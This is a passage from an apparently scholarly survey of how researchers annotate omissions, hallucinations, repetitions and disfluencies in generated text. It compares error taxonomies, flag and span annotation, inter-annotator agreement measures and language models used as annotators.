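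### Omissions per output, per fact or per sentence

Huidrom's annotators marked 289 omissions in 450 outputs, whose inputs contained 1,425 facts. That is 64 omissions per 100 outputs, or 20 per 100 facts. Because the annotators marked parts of facts, the rate can also be expressed as about 7 omissions per 100 parts.

The choice between counting omissions per fact and per output matters most when inputs differ in length. Huidrom reports 0.17 omissions per fact for inputs with one fact and 0.30 for inputs with six, which is less than twice as many. Per output, the figure rises from 0.17 to 1.8, almost eleven times as many, because longer inputs contain more facts to omit. Counting per fact is therefore better for judging how well a system handles long inputs, though the count per output is more useful to someone who has to correct them.

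The Prague omission rate counts an output that lacks one of seven facts the same as an output that lacks five. The rate will usually rise with input length even if the system's chance of dropping any given fact stays the same.

Dušek, Novikova and Rieser (2019), in *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation*, divided by source facts in a competition for systems that write restaurant descriptions. The input there is a list of slots, such as the price range, each with a value. A script compared the slots with the text and calculated a slot error rate:

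slot error rate = (missed + added + wrong values + repeated) / number of slots in the input

This rate combines omissions with three other errors, so it gives the same score to a system that drops a slot and one that repeats a slot. It can also exceed 100%, since a text can add or repeat any number of things. Crowdworkers separately marked missed and added information. Their count of fully correct texts differed from the script's, although the two methods mostly showed the same trends across systems.

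Rates per sentence need similar care. In the study of doctors' notes by Asgari and colleagues, omissions were 2.3 times as common as hallucinations per sentence checked but nine times as common per note, because the transcripts had far more sentences than the notes. *Scaling Unsupervised Word Alignment to Documents via Structural Constraints* (2026) describes one set of annotated translations by documents with at least one omission or addition, by sentences with at least one, and by the share of characters affected. Omitted characters make up 0.2% in one language pair and 1.1% in another. A single missing word is enough for a document to count as having an omission, but it barely changes the share of characters affected.

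### HalOmi and omissions in translation

A translation should also express everything in its source, but there is no list of facts to check, so annotators compare words. For *HalOmi*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) had professional translators mark hallucinated words in machine translations and the source words that the translations omitted. The dataset covers 18 translation directions, with 144 to 197 sentence pairs for each, and includes languages with little training data, such as Yoruba and Manipuri.

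A word in the translation counts as hallucinated if no word in the source corresponds to it. To separate hallucinations from ordinary mistranslations, the annotators ask three questions about the wrong word and a candidate in the source:

- Do the two words belong to the same general category of meaning?
- Is there a semantic connection between them?
- Can the annotator think of a reasonable theory of how one led to the other?

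A word is a hallucination only if all three answers are no. The last question is easy to answer yes to, so more imaginative annotators will find fewer hallucinations.

Both kinds of error have the same severity levels, which depend on the number of words affected. An error is "word-level" if it affects one or two words, "partial" if it affects at least three, and "full" if it affects all the words or all but one or two. These levels are easy to apply but are a poor guide to how much meaning is lost. For example, two Spanish translations both have partial omissions. One leaves out "in a way" from a sentence about televisions made in a way to please the general public, while the other leaves out a whole sentence explaining that robbers had left a famous tomb almost untouched. Dale and colleagues acknowledge that the levels don't measure how inadequate a translation is.

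Dale and colleagues hired two translators per language, who had to score at least 96% on a 15-item test. If each item was marked right or wrong, they had to get all 15 right, since 14 would be only 93%. Candidates who failed received detailed feedback and could try once more. The test contained nine hallucinations, five mistranslations and one incomprehensible sentence. No item was designed specifically to test omissions, although some of the hallucinated translations probably contained them. Passing the test is therefore better evidence that the translators could tell a hallucination from a mistranslation than that they could find missing content.

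One translator then annotated the real data and the other reviewed the annotations. A reviewer can catch slips, but may also accept a debatable mark they would not have made. Because the reviewer saw the first translator's work, there are not two independent sets of labels to compare, and Dale and colleagues report no agreement figure. At least 17% of the translations in every direction have omissions, but the system would presumably omit content less often in normal use, because Dale and colleagues selected many of the translations after automatic tools had flagged them as suspicious.

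Later researchers have mainly used HalOmi's human labels to test automatic tools. *OTTAWA* (2024) uses its 2,865 examples to test a word aligner, which matches words in the source to words in the translation. Unmatched words may indicate an omission or a hallucination. *Word Alignment as Preference for Machine Translation* (2024) uses the labels to check two automatic measures of how much of the source a translation covers, one from GPT-4 and one from a word aligner. *M^2PO* (2025) uses them to examine how general quality scores behave as coverage falls; partial errors are common where coverage is between 30 and 80. All three papers inherit HalOmi's word-count levels, so a detector can score well by ranking errors by length, even if it can't distinguish a harmless missing phrase from a serious one.

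### Two questions in one: disfluency

The Prague question about disfluencies covers both grammar errors and text that is hard to read. Most fluent speakers would agree that "The A-Rosa Luna length are 125.8 metres" is ungrammatical. But a grammatical sentence can still be tiring to read: "John E Blaha, born, on 26 August 1942, in San Antonio, was, by occupation, a fighter pilot." Whether this counts as hard to read depends on the reader. An expert who has read hundreds of such outputs may no longer notice the problem, while a newcomer might flag it at once.

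The combined rate can therefore hide differences between systems. In the 2025 study by Lango and Dušek, BART, Llama and the rule-based programs had almost the same rate. This could mean that the three systems write equally well, or that they have different problems. For example, the rule-based programs might mostly join sentence patterns ungrammatically, while Llama writes correct sentences that are too long.

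The WebNLG organisers ask about grammar and fluency separately. According to Huidrom, their 2017 evaluation had one scale for grammaticality and another for fluency. In 2020, a question on "text structure" covered grammar, and a question on fluency asked, among other things, whether there was any part the annotator would change, which openly invites personal preference. Kasner and Dušek (2022), in *Neural Pipeline for Zero-Shot Data-to-Text Generation*, counted grammar errors and disfluencies together, as in the Prague scheme. They describe most of those in the restaurant descriptions as minor, such as a missing "is". Combining the two is reasonable when a study is about factual errors and only checks whether the language has become worse.

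Annotators can disagree about grammar even when they mark it separately from style. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, compared how different annotators had marked the same long translations. Their agreement score would be 1 if every error marked by one annotator overlapped with an error of the same category marked by the other. Agreement was about as low for grammar (0.18) as for awkward phrasing (0.19), and higher for omissions (0.36). To agree, annotators had to mark the same place and choose the same category, which is much harder than answering yes or no about a short text.

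Poor language can also affect judgements about content. *Two Reproductions of a Human-Assessed Comparative Evaluation* (Huidrom, Dušek and colleagues, 2022) examines texts whose meaning crowdworkers had rated for WebNLG. One of its labels, "bad sentence", is for texts that express the facts correctly but probably got a low rating because they read badly. An annotator applied it to the statement that Atlantic City "comes from the united states". In the original study, annotators gave this label to 14 of 100 texts. The rating and an automatic checker had disagreed on 99 of the 100 texts, so the share among ordinary texts is probably lower. Separate questions, as in the Prague scheme, at least let an annotator record bad language without claiming that a fact is wrong.

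### Repeated words, repeated facts and loops

For the Prague question about repetitions, annotators judge whether the output mentions information twice, which can include normal prose. For example, "John E Blaha was born in San Antonio on 26 August 1942. The San Antonio native worked as a fighter pilot" gives the birthplace twice, but many journalists write this way to avoid starting every sentence with the same name. An annotator who follows the question's wording literally will flag the repetition, while one who looks for faults may not.

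Other definitions are based on wording. Huidrom and Belz define duplication as content that the output repeats verbatim without a corresponding repetition in the input. The San Antonio sentence is not duplication under this definition. Huidrom's thesis uses nearly the same definition, but its step-by-step instructions include close paraphrases, which "verbatim" rules out. PolyTope covers only unnecessary repetition. This exempts deliberate restatement, but annotators must decide what is necessary. By contrast, one definition that Huidrom quotes from earlier work includes words that a writer repeats "on purpose".

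Huidrom's annotators marked only 27 repetitions in 450 outputs, six of them from one system, so a small change in the definition of a repetition can alter the results considerably. The thesis reports a strong negative correlation (−0.87) between repetitions and omissions for rule-based systems. However, this is based on three systems with two, one and two repetitions, and one more repetition in any of them would change it substantially.

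Speech recognisers produce a different kind of repetition, in which the program gets stuck and writes the same word or phrase again and again. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026), in *HALAS*, collected transcripts by seven speech recognisers of short recordings from companies' earnings calls. Paid annotators listened to each recording and marked the errors under one of three tags:

| In the recording | In the transcript | Tag |
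|---|---|---|
| Different words | "thank you" once | Hallucination |
| "thank you" once | "thank you" many times | Looping |
| Different words | "thank you" many times | Looping hallucination |

The examples in the table are invented, but the distinctions follow the instructions. The two looping tags differ in whether the speaker ever said the repeated words, so annotators need the recording to choose between them. They also need it to tell looping from real repetition, because if a speaker says a word three times, the transcript should contain it three times.

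Two annotators judged each recording independently and a third settled disagreements. The two annotators' initial chance-corrected agreement was 0.87, but this mostly reflects agreement about hallucinations, which occurred in 30.9% of the transcripts on average, compared with 1.1% for loops. Barański and colleagues chose these recordings because the recognisers disagreed about them, so the percentages don't measure how often these errors occur in ordinary use.

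A rate per transcript also doesn't measure how long the loops are. Canary-1B-Flash looped most often, in 3.1% of cases, and had a word error rate of 110.5%. A word error rate can exceed 100% only if the transcripts contain extra words, and long loops are a likely source. Barański and colleagues removed loops before calculating how much the recognisers disagreed, so that the loops wouldn't dominate the selection of recordings.

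### A wrong birth year

Researchers count incorrect facts in several ways. Suppose a system writes that Blaha was born on 26 August 1943 instead of 1942. The year is a hallucination because the source doesn't support it, but the correct year is also missing, which seems like an omission.

| Scheme | How an annotator or program would record the wrong year | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Prague questions | Hallucination, and perhaps omission | 1 or 2 |
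| Huidrom | Omission in the input and addition in the output | 2 |
| Slot error rate | Wrong value | 1 |
| Huidrom and Belz | Substitution | 1 |
| Dale and colleagues | Mistranslation | 0 |

The last row has no errors because the two years clearly belong to the same category of meaning, and HalOmi covers only hallucinations and omissions.

Huidrom's annotators received notes with examples in addition to the definitions. They were instructed in these notes to mark a wrong date as both an omission and an addition, even though the definitions exclude errors that an editor would have to correct by replacing something. The same applies to a shortened name, such as "hotel bella sky copenhagen" for "AC Hotel Bella Sky Copenhagen".

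Under this rule, every wrong value adds one to both the omission count and the addition count, so a system that makes many such mistakes will have many of both even if it never drops a fact or invents one. This affects the correlation between the two counts, which is 0.715 across the 15 systems. Huidrom suggests that systems which fail to include expected content may compensate by adding something else. Some of the correlation may be real, since weak systems tend to make more errors of every kind, but we can't tell how much from the published counts.

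Lango and Dušek's published definitions leave unclear whether a wrong value should also count as an omission, and annotators may have treated such cases differently. In the 2025 results, the rule-based programs had no hallucinations, so if the flags are right, their omissions must be facts that the programs left out. BART had many hallucinations, and some of its omissions may be wrong values that annotators flagged as both hallucinations and omissions. The difference in missing facts could therefore be smaller than the published omission rates of 25% and 6% suggest.

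When a text contains two types of error, researchers can also count only one of them. In their summary figures, Dale and colleagues count a translation with both a hallucination and an omission only as a hallucination. Most full hallucinations are also full omissions, which makes sense because a translation unrelated to the source cannot express its content. Counting these translations only as hallucinations avoids double counting but leaves some of the worst omissions out of the omission figure.

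### Checking the labels a second time

Hallucination and omission can also be combined in one label. *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference* (Dušek and Kasner, 2020) presents an automatic checker that turns each input fact into a simple sentence, then tests whether the output follows from the facts and whether each fact follows from the output. If the first test fails, the output contains a hallucination, and if the second fails, it contains an omission. An output with a wrong birth year should fail both tests, and the checker then labels it "hallucination+omission".

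This label hides partial agreement. Dušek and Kasner examined 100 restaurant descriptions that the checker and the competition's script had labeled differently. In 12 of these cases, both had found an omission, but only one had also found a hallucination. Separate yes/no flags would show agreement about omissions and disagreement about hallucinations in those 12 cases.

Dušek and Kasner read the texts to decide which label was right in each case. They did the same for 100 WebNLG texts, comparing the checker with labels based on crowdworkers' ratings. In 2022, they repeated the work with Huidrom and colleagues, and two other researchers from the team did it for the first time. Some judgements are missing, so not every column adds up to 100 for each dataset.

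| Which label was right? | Original study | Same people, 2022 | New people, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants: script | 34 | 36 | 41 |
| Restaurants: checker | 45 | 48 | 44 |
| Restaurants: neither, or undecided | 18 | 16 | 15 |
| WebNLG: crowdworkers | 51 | 38 | 59 |
| WebNLG: checker | 42 | 40 | 35 |
| WebNLG: neither, or undecided | 7 | 15 | 6 |

For restaurants, both pairs gave the same verdict as the original study in 81% of cases. For WebNLG, Dušek and Kasner matched their own earlier verdicts in only 50% of cases, while the newcomers matched them in 73%. Dušek and Kasner had originally divided the texts between them without recording who judged which, so for the comparison the team drew half the new verdicts at random from each man. Many of the comparisons may therefore be between one man's old verdict and the other's new one, and the 50% figure doesn't necessarily mean that either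 changed his mind about half the texts.

The annotators also gave reasons for the wrong labels, and these varied far more. One category was for texts that the checker or the crowdworkers had wrongly accepted, with no more specific explanation. One newcomer put 48 of the WebNLG texts in it and the other put none. Dušek and Kasner had never written down instructions for the original study, so the team had to write them for the reproduction. Huidrom and colleagues think that more precise instructions and more training would have reduced the variation. That seems right at least for the reasons, because the difference of 48 to 0 suggests that the two newcomers understood the category differently.

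### Translating between category lists

Huidrom and Belz's consensus taxonomy provides common terms for content errors. It merges the categories of 15 published schemes, ten of them for machine translation, under omission, addition and substitution. The taxonomy records severity, the number of words and the kind of content (such as names or numbers) separately, since these can apply to any error. It leaves out disfluencies because they concern form. The table uses the taxonomy to compare three of the lists in this section.

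| Fault in the output | Prague questions | Kasner and Dušek | Slot error rate | Consensus taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fact is missing | Omission | Omission | Missed | Omission |
| A fact is invented | Major hallucination | Hallucination | Added | Addition |
| A value is wrong | Minor or major hallucination, perhaps omission | No separate category | Wrong value | Substitution |
| Two facts are wrongly combined | Major hallucination, perhaps omission | Incorrect fact merging | No separate category | Substitution |
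| A fact appears twice | Repetition | Redundancy | Repeated | Addition (duplication), if verbatim |
| The grammar is wrong | Disfluency | Grammar error or disfluency | Not counted | Not included |

Wrongly combined facts are the hardest errors to translate from one list to another, while missing facts are easy. Huidrom and colleagues quote a WebNLG text about a football club, FC Dinamo Batumi. According to the data, Levan Khomeriki manages the club and Aleksandre Guruli plays for it. In the output, the club is "at" Khomeriki and manages Guruli. Every name comes from the source, so an annotator who checks only the names will find nothing wrong. Under the Prague questions, this is a major hallucination, arguably an omission, and certainly a disfluency. Kasner and Dušek found such errors in the WebNLG outputs of all their systems. These errors were much less of a problem in the restaurant data,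 since all the facts in an input concern the same restaurant.

Some annotation schemes don't fit the taxonomy neatly. Huidrom and Belz list categories such as "incorrect number" and "incorrect named entity", from one data-to-text generation scheme, under omission, addition and substitution alike. A researcher who has only the old counts would have to reread the texts to divide those counts among the three. The appendix also places one translation scheme's "omission" category under additions, apparently by mistake.

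In the taxonomy, an error is an omission only if the output makes no attempt to express the missing content, and a substitution is never also counted as an omission plus an addition. The wrong birth year would therefore be only a substitution. But Huidrom and Belz published the taxonomy before testing it, and when Huidrom later tried out the categories for the thesis, substitutions proved too demanding for annotators to mark reliably word by word. The study went ahead without a substitution category, so wrong dates ended up in two categories.

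Users of the Prague questions could solve most of the problem without a new category by telling annotators to flag a wrong value only as a hallucination, and to flag an omission only if the output gives no value for the fact, right or wrong. Annotators would still have to decide which fact a wrong value corresponds to, which is difficult for the football club but easy for a birth year.

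## Flagging whole outputs or marking the exact words

However carefully researchers define their categories, a yes/no error flag doesn't record how many errors of a kind an output contains, or where they are. Span annotation does. The annotator marks the exact words that are wrong and gives each marked stretch, or span, a label. Take an invented hotel with four facts in the source:

- Hotel Aurora | rooms | 40
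- Hotel Aurora | location | harbour
- Hotel Aurora | breakfast | included
- Hotel Aurora | parking | none

A system writes: "The Aurora has 48 rooms and stands on the harbour, a short walk from the cathedral. Breakfast is included, and guests can park for free." This output has three errors.

| Method | What the annotator records |
|---|---|
| Error flag | Major hallucination: yes |
| Span annotation | "48": wrong number |
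| | "a short walk from the cathedral": not in the data |
| | "can park for free": contradicts the data |

If the developers correct the parking error and remove the mention of the cathedral, the flag is still "yes", but the number of spans falls from three to one. Spans in the output can't record omissions, so *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) recommends combining span annotation with another method when omissions matter.

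### The effect of length

Like the omission rate, other flag rates usually rise with length. Suppose a system makes an average of *d* errors per 100 words, scattered at random. The share of its outputs with at least one error is then 1 − e^(−*dn*/100), where *n* is the length in words. For a system with one error every 200 words (*d* = 0.5), the flag rate rises steeply with length:

| Length of output | Errors per 100 words | Outputs flagged |
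|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 0.5 | 22% |
| 100 words | 0.5 | 39% |
| 300 words | 0.5 | 78% |
| 600 words | 0.5 | 95% |

Real systems can also compare differently depending on whether we count flagged outputs or marked spans. For *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) had annotators mark hallucinated spans in nearly 18,000 responses by six language models, which answered questions from retrieved passages, described businesses from structured data, or summarised news. In question answering, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B both had 0.59 hallucinated spans per 100 words, but 52% of Llama's answers contained at least one, compared with 38% of Mistral's. Calculating from the published counts gives an average length of about 170 words for Llama's answers and 100 for Mistral's. This difference is enough to explain why more of Llama's answers contained a hallucination even though the rate per 100 words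 was the same.

Both flag rates are lower than the formula predicts (64% and 45%), probably because errors cluster. An answer with one error often has another, and the second error doesn't add a flag.

The number of errors per 100 words can also change with length. Niu and colleagues found that hallucinations were more common towards the end of answers and news summaries, so longer ones may contain more of them per word. A system can also lower its error rate by padding its text with correct but useless sentences.

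### Marking errors in basketball reports

Flags can fail to distinguish between systems when texts are long. Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, collected 21 computer-written reports of basketball games, averaging 289 words, and their annotators found 418 errors. At about 20 errors per report, nearly every report would be flagged for inaccurate content. Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan (2023), in *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text*, applied the method to 90 reports by three systems and found averages of 24.3, 18.8 and 16.8 errors per report, differences that flagging whole reports would hide.

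Unlike the Prague annotators, those who checked the basketball reports judged them against what really happened, which they could look up on a statistics website. If the data show only that the Memphis Grizzlies played at home, a system that adds "in Memphis" makes an inference that is nearly always right. Thomson and Reiter want systems to make such inferences, so they count one as an error only when the team played elsewhere. They don't count omissions as errors, because the reports are summaries.

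The annotators sort errors into six categories. Most of the examples below come from a report about a game between the Grizzlies and the Phoenix Suns. Thomson and Reiter assembled this report from fragments of real outputs.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Name | "Monday", for a game played on a Wednesday |
| Number | 59 points in the first half, when the team scored 46 |
| Word | A "strong" first half, when the team played badly |
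| Context | Isaiah Thomas "added" 15 points, in a passage about the Grizzlies; he did score 15, but for the Suns |
| Not checkable | A player's scoring average for the season up to that day |
| Other | A phrase that makes no sense |

Choosing the span is harder than choosing the category. Suppose a report credits Lou Williams with 30 points and six rebounds, but those figures belong to Solomon Hill. An annotator could mark both numbers as wrong, or only the name. Annotators must choose the option with the fewest errors, so they mark "Lou Williams". Spans may not overlap. If both numbers in a score such as "30-20" are wrong, they count as two errors.

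The rule about the fewest errors doesn't always help in practice. One sentence gave a nonexistent player, "Dwyane Dragic", a mixture of two real players' statistics. One annotator took him for Goran Dragić and marked seven errors. Another took him for Lou Williams and marked nine, but that reading required changing fewer characters. The first reading follows the rule, but Thomson and colleagues admit that it isn't clear which one is correct, and annotators can't be expected to try every possible reading of a garbled sentence.

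Three people annotate each report. Thomson and Reiter tried five, which cost more and changed the results little. They recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. To qualify, candidates had to find at least 70% of the known errors in a test report. Of the 18 people who tried in 2020, ten made no effort, four failed, and one passed but did no further work, which left the three they needed. Checking one report costs about $30 and takes half an hour of a researcher's time.

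A curator, in these studies one of the researchers, then merges the three sets of marks and keeps the errors that at least two annotators found. The curator ignores trivial differences, such as "Boston Celtics" versus "the Boston Celtics", and looks for cases where annotators marked the same problem in different ways. If one annotator marks the name "Durant" and another marks his points and rebounds, the curator records a single name error found by two people, and notes that only one of them chose that category and marked those words.

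Thomson and Reiter report a high chance-corrected agreement of 0.79 on the type of error, apparently calculated after they corrected marks that broke the rules. This figure does not measure agreement on where each error starts and ends. Exact matches were much less common. In the later study, all three annotators chose the same words and category for 1,040 of 1,836 errors (57%).

Thomson and colleagues showed the other 796 errors to four people, and at least three of the four confirmed that 759 (95%) were real. Three of these judges had made the original annotations, so they were not fully independent, but they didn't see their earlier marks. Annotators can evidently disagree about a span, or overlook an error, and still accept it when someone points it out. Each original annotator had found only 82 to 87% of the confirmed errors, which is a good reason to use three.

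### Disagreements about boundaries

In *RAGTruth*, two annotators marked each response, with a third review if their marks differed considerably. The two annotators agreed on 91.8% of responses but only 78.8% at the span level. These percentages are not fully comparable, because span agreement depends on how much overlap counts as a match, and two annotators who guessed would agree on about half the yes/no answers for whole responses. Still, lower agreement would be expected when annotators also have to agree on boundaries.

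According to the source in one published example, 3D ultrasound scans are best between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy, and the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks. A model recommended 20 to 32 weeks "for the best pictures". The annotator marked eleven words, from "between" to "pictures". Another annotator could have found the same error but marked only the two numbers, or only "for the best pictures", since the sentence would be correct without that phrase. *Enoki* (2026), which presents a hallucination detector, reports that annotators frequently mark a whole phrase around an error. A detector that marks only the wrong word then loses points, even though its marking is more precise than the annotator's.

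Annotators sometimes disagree about spans because they disagree about whether there is an error at all. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), on hallucinations by models that process images and text, therefore reports agreement separately for the presence of a hallucination, its label and its span. Agreement on one of these was higher when annotators agreed on the others.

The boundaries of an error are particularly hard to mark in answers to open questions. In *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined the Chinese part of Mu-SHROOM, a collection of answers with marked hallucinations. They point out that one annotator may mark a noun, another the phrase around it and a third the whole sentence, all for the same error. In one answer, the final labels covered only the first two characters of the three-character word for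 "producer".

Their remedy is to have people correct the answer instead of marking it. Forty participants each rewrote 15 answers in a word processor that tracked changes, and four people corrected each of the 150 answers. Any word a participant deleted counted as hallucinated. Agreement, measured as the average share of pairs of annotators who treated a word or symbol the same way, was 0.756 for rewriting and 0.462 for the original span annotation.

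Rewriting probably helps, because people can see whether their corrected sentence works. But the comparison overstates the benefit, because the rewriters could use Google or GPT-4o while the original annotators had only Wikipedia, and different people did the two tasks. The lower figure is also suspicious, since annotators who tossed a coin for every word would reach 0.5. Perhaps the calculation left out words that nobody marked, on which everyone agreed.

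The rewriting method also counts some true words as hallucinations, which may partly explain why it found more of them. One answer named *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* as David Sandberg's first film and added that it won the Palme d'Or at Cannes. The participant replaced the film with *Lights Out* and deleted the sentence about the prize. That sentence was true of the original film and became irrelevant only after the correction.

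Researchers can also choose the spans themselves, so annotators don't have to decide where an error begins and ends. In *SpanUQ* (2026), five people judged highlighted passages as correct or incorrect, and their verdicts matched an automatic method's for 89.4% of 2,000 spans, a chance-corrected agreement of 0.618. These figures measure agreement with a program, not agreement among the annotators. With preselected spans, annotators can't report errors outside the highlighted words.

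### Two ways of checking hotel advertisements

*Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) used both methods on hotel "highlights", one-line advertisements that a language model writes from a hotel's description and reviews. Vague praise such as "a local gem" did not count as an error.

Schmidtová and colleagues had category labels for 120 highlights from an earlier study, in which 30 evaluators per highlight chose between no errors, a hallucination, a contradiction or both. After the researchers removed people who missed a very obvious hallucination, 19 to 22 judgements remained for each highlight. The evaluators often disagreed, so the researchers scored each highlight by the share who saw a hallucination. Even the number of words that a highlight shared with the description correlated fairly well with this score (0.63), which would be unlikely if the answers were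 mostly noise.

Schmidtová and colleagues had poor results when they crowdsourced span annotation. They paid 124 crowdworkers to mark incorrect, misleading or uncheckable information in 496 highlights, with two workers per highlight. They ran three pilot studies, paid a bonus for careful work and spent almost £800, but only 24% of the workers passed the attention checks. One check was a highlight that mentioned views across the Hudson River from a hotel in Dubai. When experts examined 60 of the marked spans, they found no error in 32 of them.

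The researchers compared the two sets of marks using F1, a score that is 1 if the marks are identical and 0 if they never overlap. It was 0.20 for hotels with longer descriptions and 0.11 for those with shorter ones. Ignoring the labels raised it to 0.34 and 0.28. False alarms seem to have been more common with the longer descriptions, even though agreement was higher there. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers marked correct information when they couldn't quickly find it in the description. Two workers who both missed the same information would then agree on a mark that was wrong.

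The study doesn't compare the methods fairly. The highlights and evaluators differed, and the researchers seem to have kept the span annotations of workers who failed the checks. Ten times as many people judged each highlight in the category task, so individual mistakes mattered less there. Still, for a single sentence of advertising, the spans don't seem to have added enough to justify the effort.

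### Language models as span annotators

A language model can mark spans for much less money than crowdworkers can. Kasner and colleagues gave six models the same guidelines as human annotators and had them check weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports that language models had written from data. Crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test cost about $500 per 1,000 texts and took 129 seconds per text, while OpenAI's o3-mini cost $3.60 and took 22 seconds. It was also one of three models that mostly matched or exceeded the agreement between two humans. On a harder task, finding 18 propaganda techniques in news articles, the models fell far short of the agreement between experts.

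The authors then judged a sample of annotations themselves and considered 49.5% of the models' annotations and 45% of the crowdworkers' fully correct. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the models' sample included the propaganda task and weighted rare types of error as heavily as common ones. But if fewer than half of the human annotations are fully correct, agreement with them is a poor test of a model.

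The hotel study has the same problem. GPT-4o marked 298 spans in the highlights from shorter descriptions, about twice as many as either group of workers. On these highlights, it agreed with the workers about as well as they agreed with each other, and it clearly fell short only on the longer descriptions. Schmidtová and colleagues nevertheless conclude that no model reached the human baseline.

Translation is a better comparison because the annotators are usually professionals. In October 2026, Almaghout and colleagues compared four models with human annotators on data from two WMT competitions. The table gives F1 scores that ignore the type of error. The two studies calculate overlap differently, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

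| Texts | Between humans | Between a model and a human |
|---|---|---|
| Translations, WMT 2023 (Almaghout and colleagues) | 0.51 | 0.39–0.44 |
| Translations, WMT 2025 (Almaghout and colleagues) | 0.45 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Hotels, longer descriptions (Schmidtová and colleagues) | 0.34 | 0.16–0.26 |
| Hotels, shorter descriptions (Schmidtová and colleagues) | 0.28 | 0.20–0.29 |

For minor errors in the 2023 data, agreement was 0.33 between humans but at most 0.17 between a model and a human. The models were also bad at counting characters, and at least 80% of the positions they gave for their spans didn't match the words they quoted. The researchers had to search the text for the quoted words instead.

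These results probably understate what the best models can do now. Almaghout and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and three open models, none of them close to the strongest available by the autumn of 2026, and ran two of them with reasoning switched off. Kasner and colleagues found that models that reasoned before answering generally did better. Researchers who want to use a newer model should test it on a sample annotated by experts, and have those experts review the cases where the model disagrees with them, since the model may be right.

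### Choosing a unit

For a WebNLG sentence that expresses one or two facts, flagging the whole output is better than marking the exact words. Such a sentence rarely has more than one error of the same kind, the error is easy to find on rereading, and annotators don't have to agree on where it starts and ends. Flags also cover omissions and awkward style, which have no obvious span. When inputs contain six or seven facts, flags begin to hide differences in the number of errors, so researchers should at least report the rates separately by input length.

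For a text of several hundred words, such as a basketball report, marking spans is worth the extra work because developers need to know whether a system makes two errors per report or twenty, and which kinds. They can still calculate the flag rate from the spans, but they can't recover the number of errors from flags. Spans can also carry extra labels. *RAGTruth*, for example, labels unsupported statements that may nevertheless be true.

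As a middle option between flagging whole outputs and marking exact words, annotators can flag each sentence separately, much as the doctors did in the study by Asgari and colleagues. This gives a rough location for each error and a known number of units, and annotators don't have to decide where an error begins. Researchers who collect spans should decide beforehand whether they need exact boundaries. They need them to test a program that highlights errors. To count the errors in a report, it is enough that two annotators marked the same error, even if their spans differ by a word such as "the".

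## How far annotators agree

In the 2023 Prague study, apparently only one annotator judged each output, so a system's error rates depend partly on who read its texts. To measure how much the choice of annotator matters, researchers have two or more people judge the same outputs independently. The simplest comparison is raw agreement, the share of answers that match. It can be high even when the annotators agree on almost none of the errors.

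### Allowing for chance

Most outputs don't contain any given error, so two people who usually answer "no" will often match by luck. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the raw agreement. Expected agreement is how often the two annotators would match if each gave as many yes answers as before but distributed them at random. In these two invented cases, two annotators answer one yes/no question about 60 outputs:

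| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Both annotators flag the output | 2 | 14 |
| Only one flags it | 16 | 2 |
| Neither flags it | 42 | 44 |
| Observed agreement | 73% | 97% |
| Expected agreement | 72% | 62.5% |
| Kappa | 0.04 | 0.91 |

In case A, each annotator flags 10 of the 60 outputs. If they flagged at random at that rate, both would flag 1/36 of the outputs and neither would flag 25/36, so they would match on 72%. They match on 44 of the 60, so kappa is (0.733 − 0.722) / (1 − 0.722) = 0.04. Of the 18 outputs that at least one annotator flags, both flag only two. In case B, each annotator flags 15 outputs, and 14 of them are the same.

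Raw agreement and kappa can put results in opposite orders. For *FFE-Hallu* (2026), a benchmark on Persian idioms and proverbs, two native speakers labelled language models' answers as correct, incorrect or hallucinated. On one task, they gave the same label to 94.0% of the answers by Qwen3-235B and 91.5% of those by GPT-4.1, but kappa was 0.58 for Qwen and 0.84 for GPT-4.1. These figures imply chance agreement of about 86% for Qwen and 47% for GPT-4.1, presumably because most of Qwen's answers fell under one label.

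According to *FFE-Hallu*, annotators easily agree on the obvious fabrications of weaker models but find the subtle errors of stronger ones harder. This explanation fits the percentages but not the kappas. However, kappa isn't clearly the better measure here, because it depends on a few exceptions when nearly all the answers have the same label.

Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to more complicated data. It compares disagreements instead of agreements:

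alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of annotators, even if some of them skipped some outputs. Fleiss' kappa also covers more than two annotators, but it requires the same number of answers for every output. Alpha can also treat some disagreements as worse than others. If annotators graded each output as "none", "minor" or "major", alpha could penalise a disagreement between "none" and "major" more than one between "minor" and "major", while the basic form of kappa treats both alike. For two annotators and a yes/no question, alpha and kappa give nearly the same results. Alpha is 0.05 in case A and 0.91 in case B.

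### The Prague check, question by question

When a second annotator repeated 60 outputs for Lango and Dušek in 2023, 86% of the answers matched, which is 258 of 300. Kappa varied enormously between questions:

| Question | Kappa | Disagreements in 60 outputs (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 0.88 | 3 |
| Major hallucination | 0.68 | 9 |
| Repetition | 0.48 | 4 |
| Minor hallucination | 0.19 | 16 |
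| Disfluency | 0.07 | 16 |

Lango and Dušek published the kappas but not the counts. The estimates assume that errors were as common in these 60 outputs as in the whole study, and that both annotators flagged errors equally often. The estimates add up to 48 disagreements, close to the 42 implied by the published 86% agreement. If they are roughly right, two of the five questions produced about two thirds of the disagreements.

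The order is plausible because checking for omissions against a short list of facts requires little judgement, while annotators can differ over how much to infer from the data and which restatements count as repetitions.

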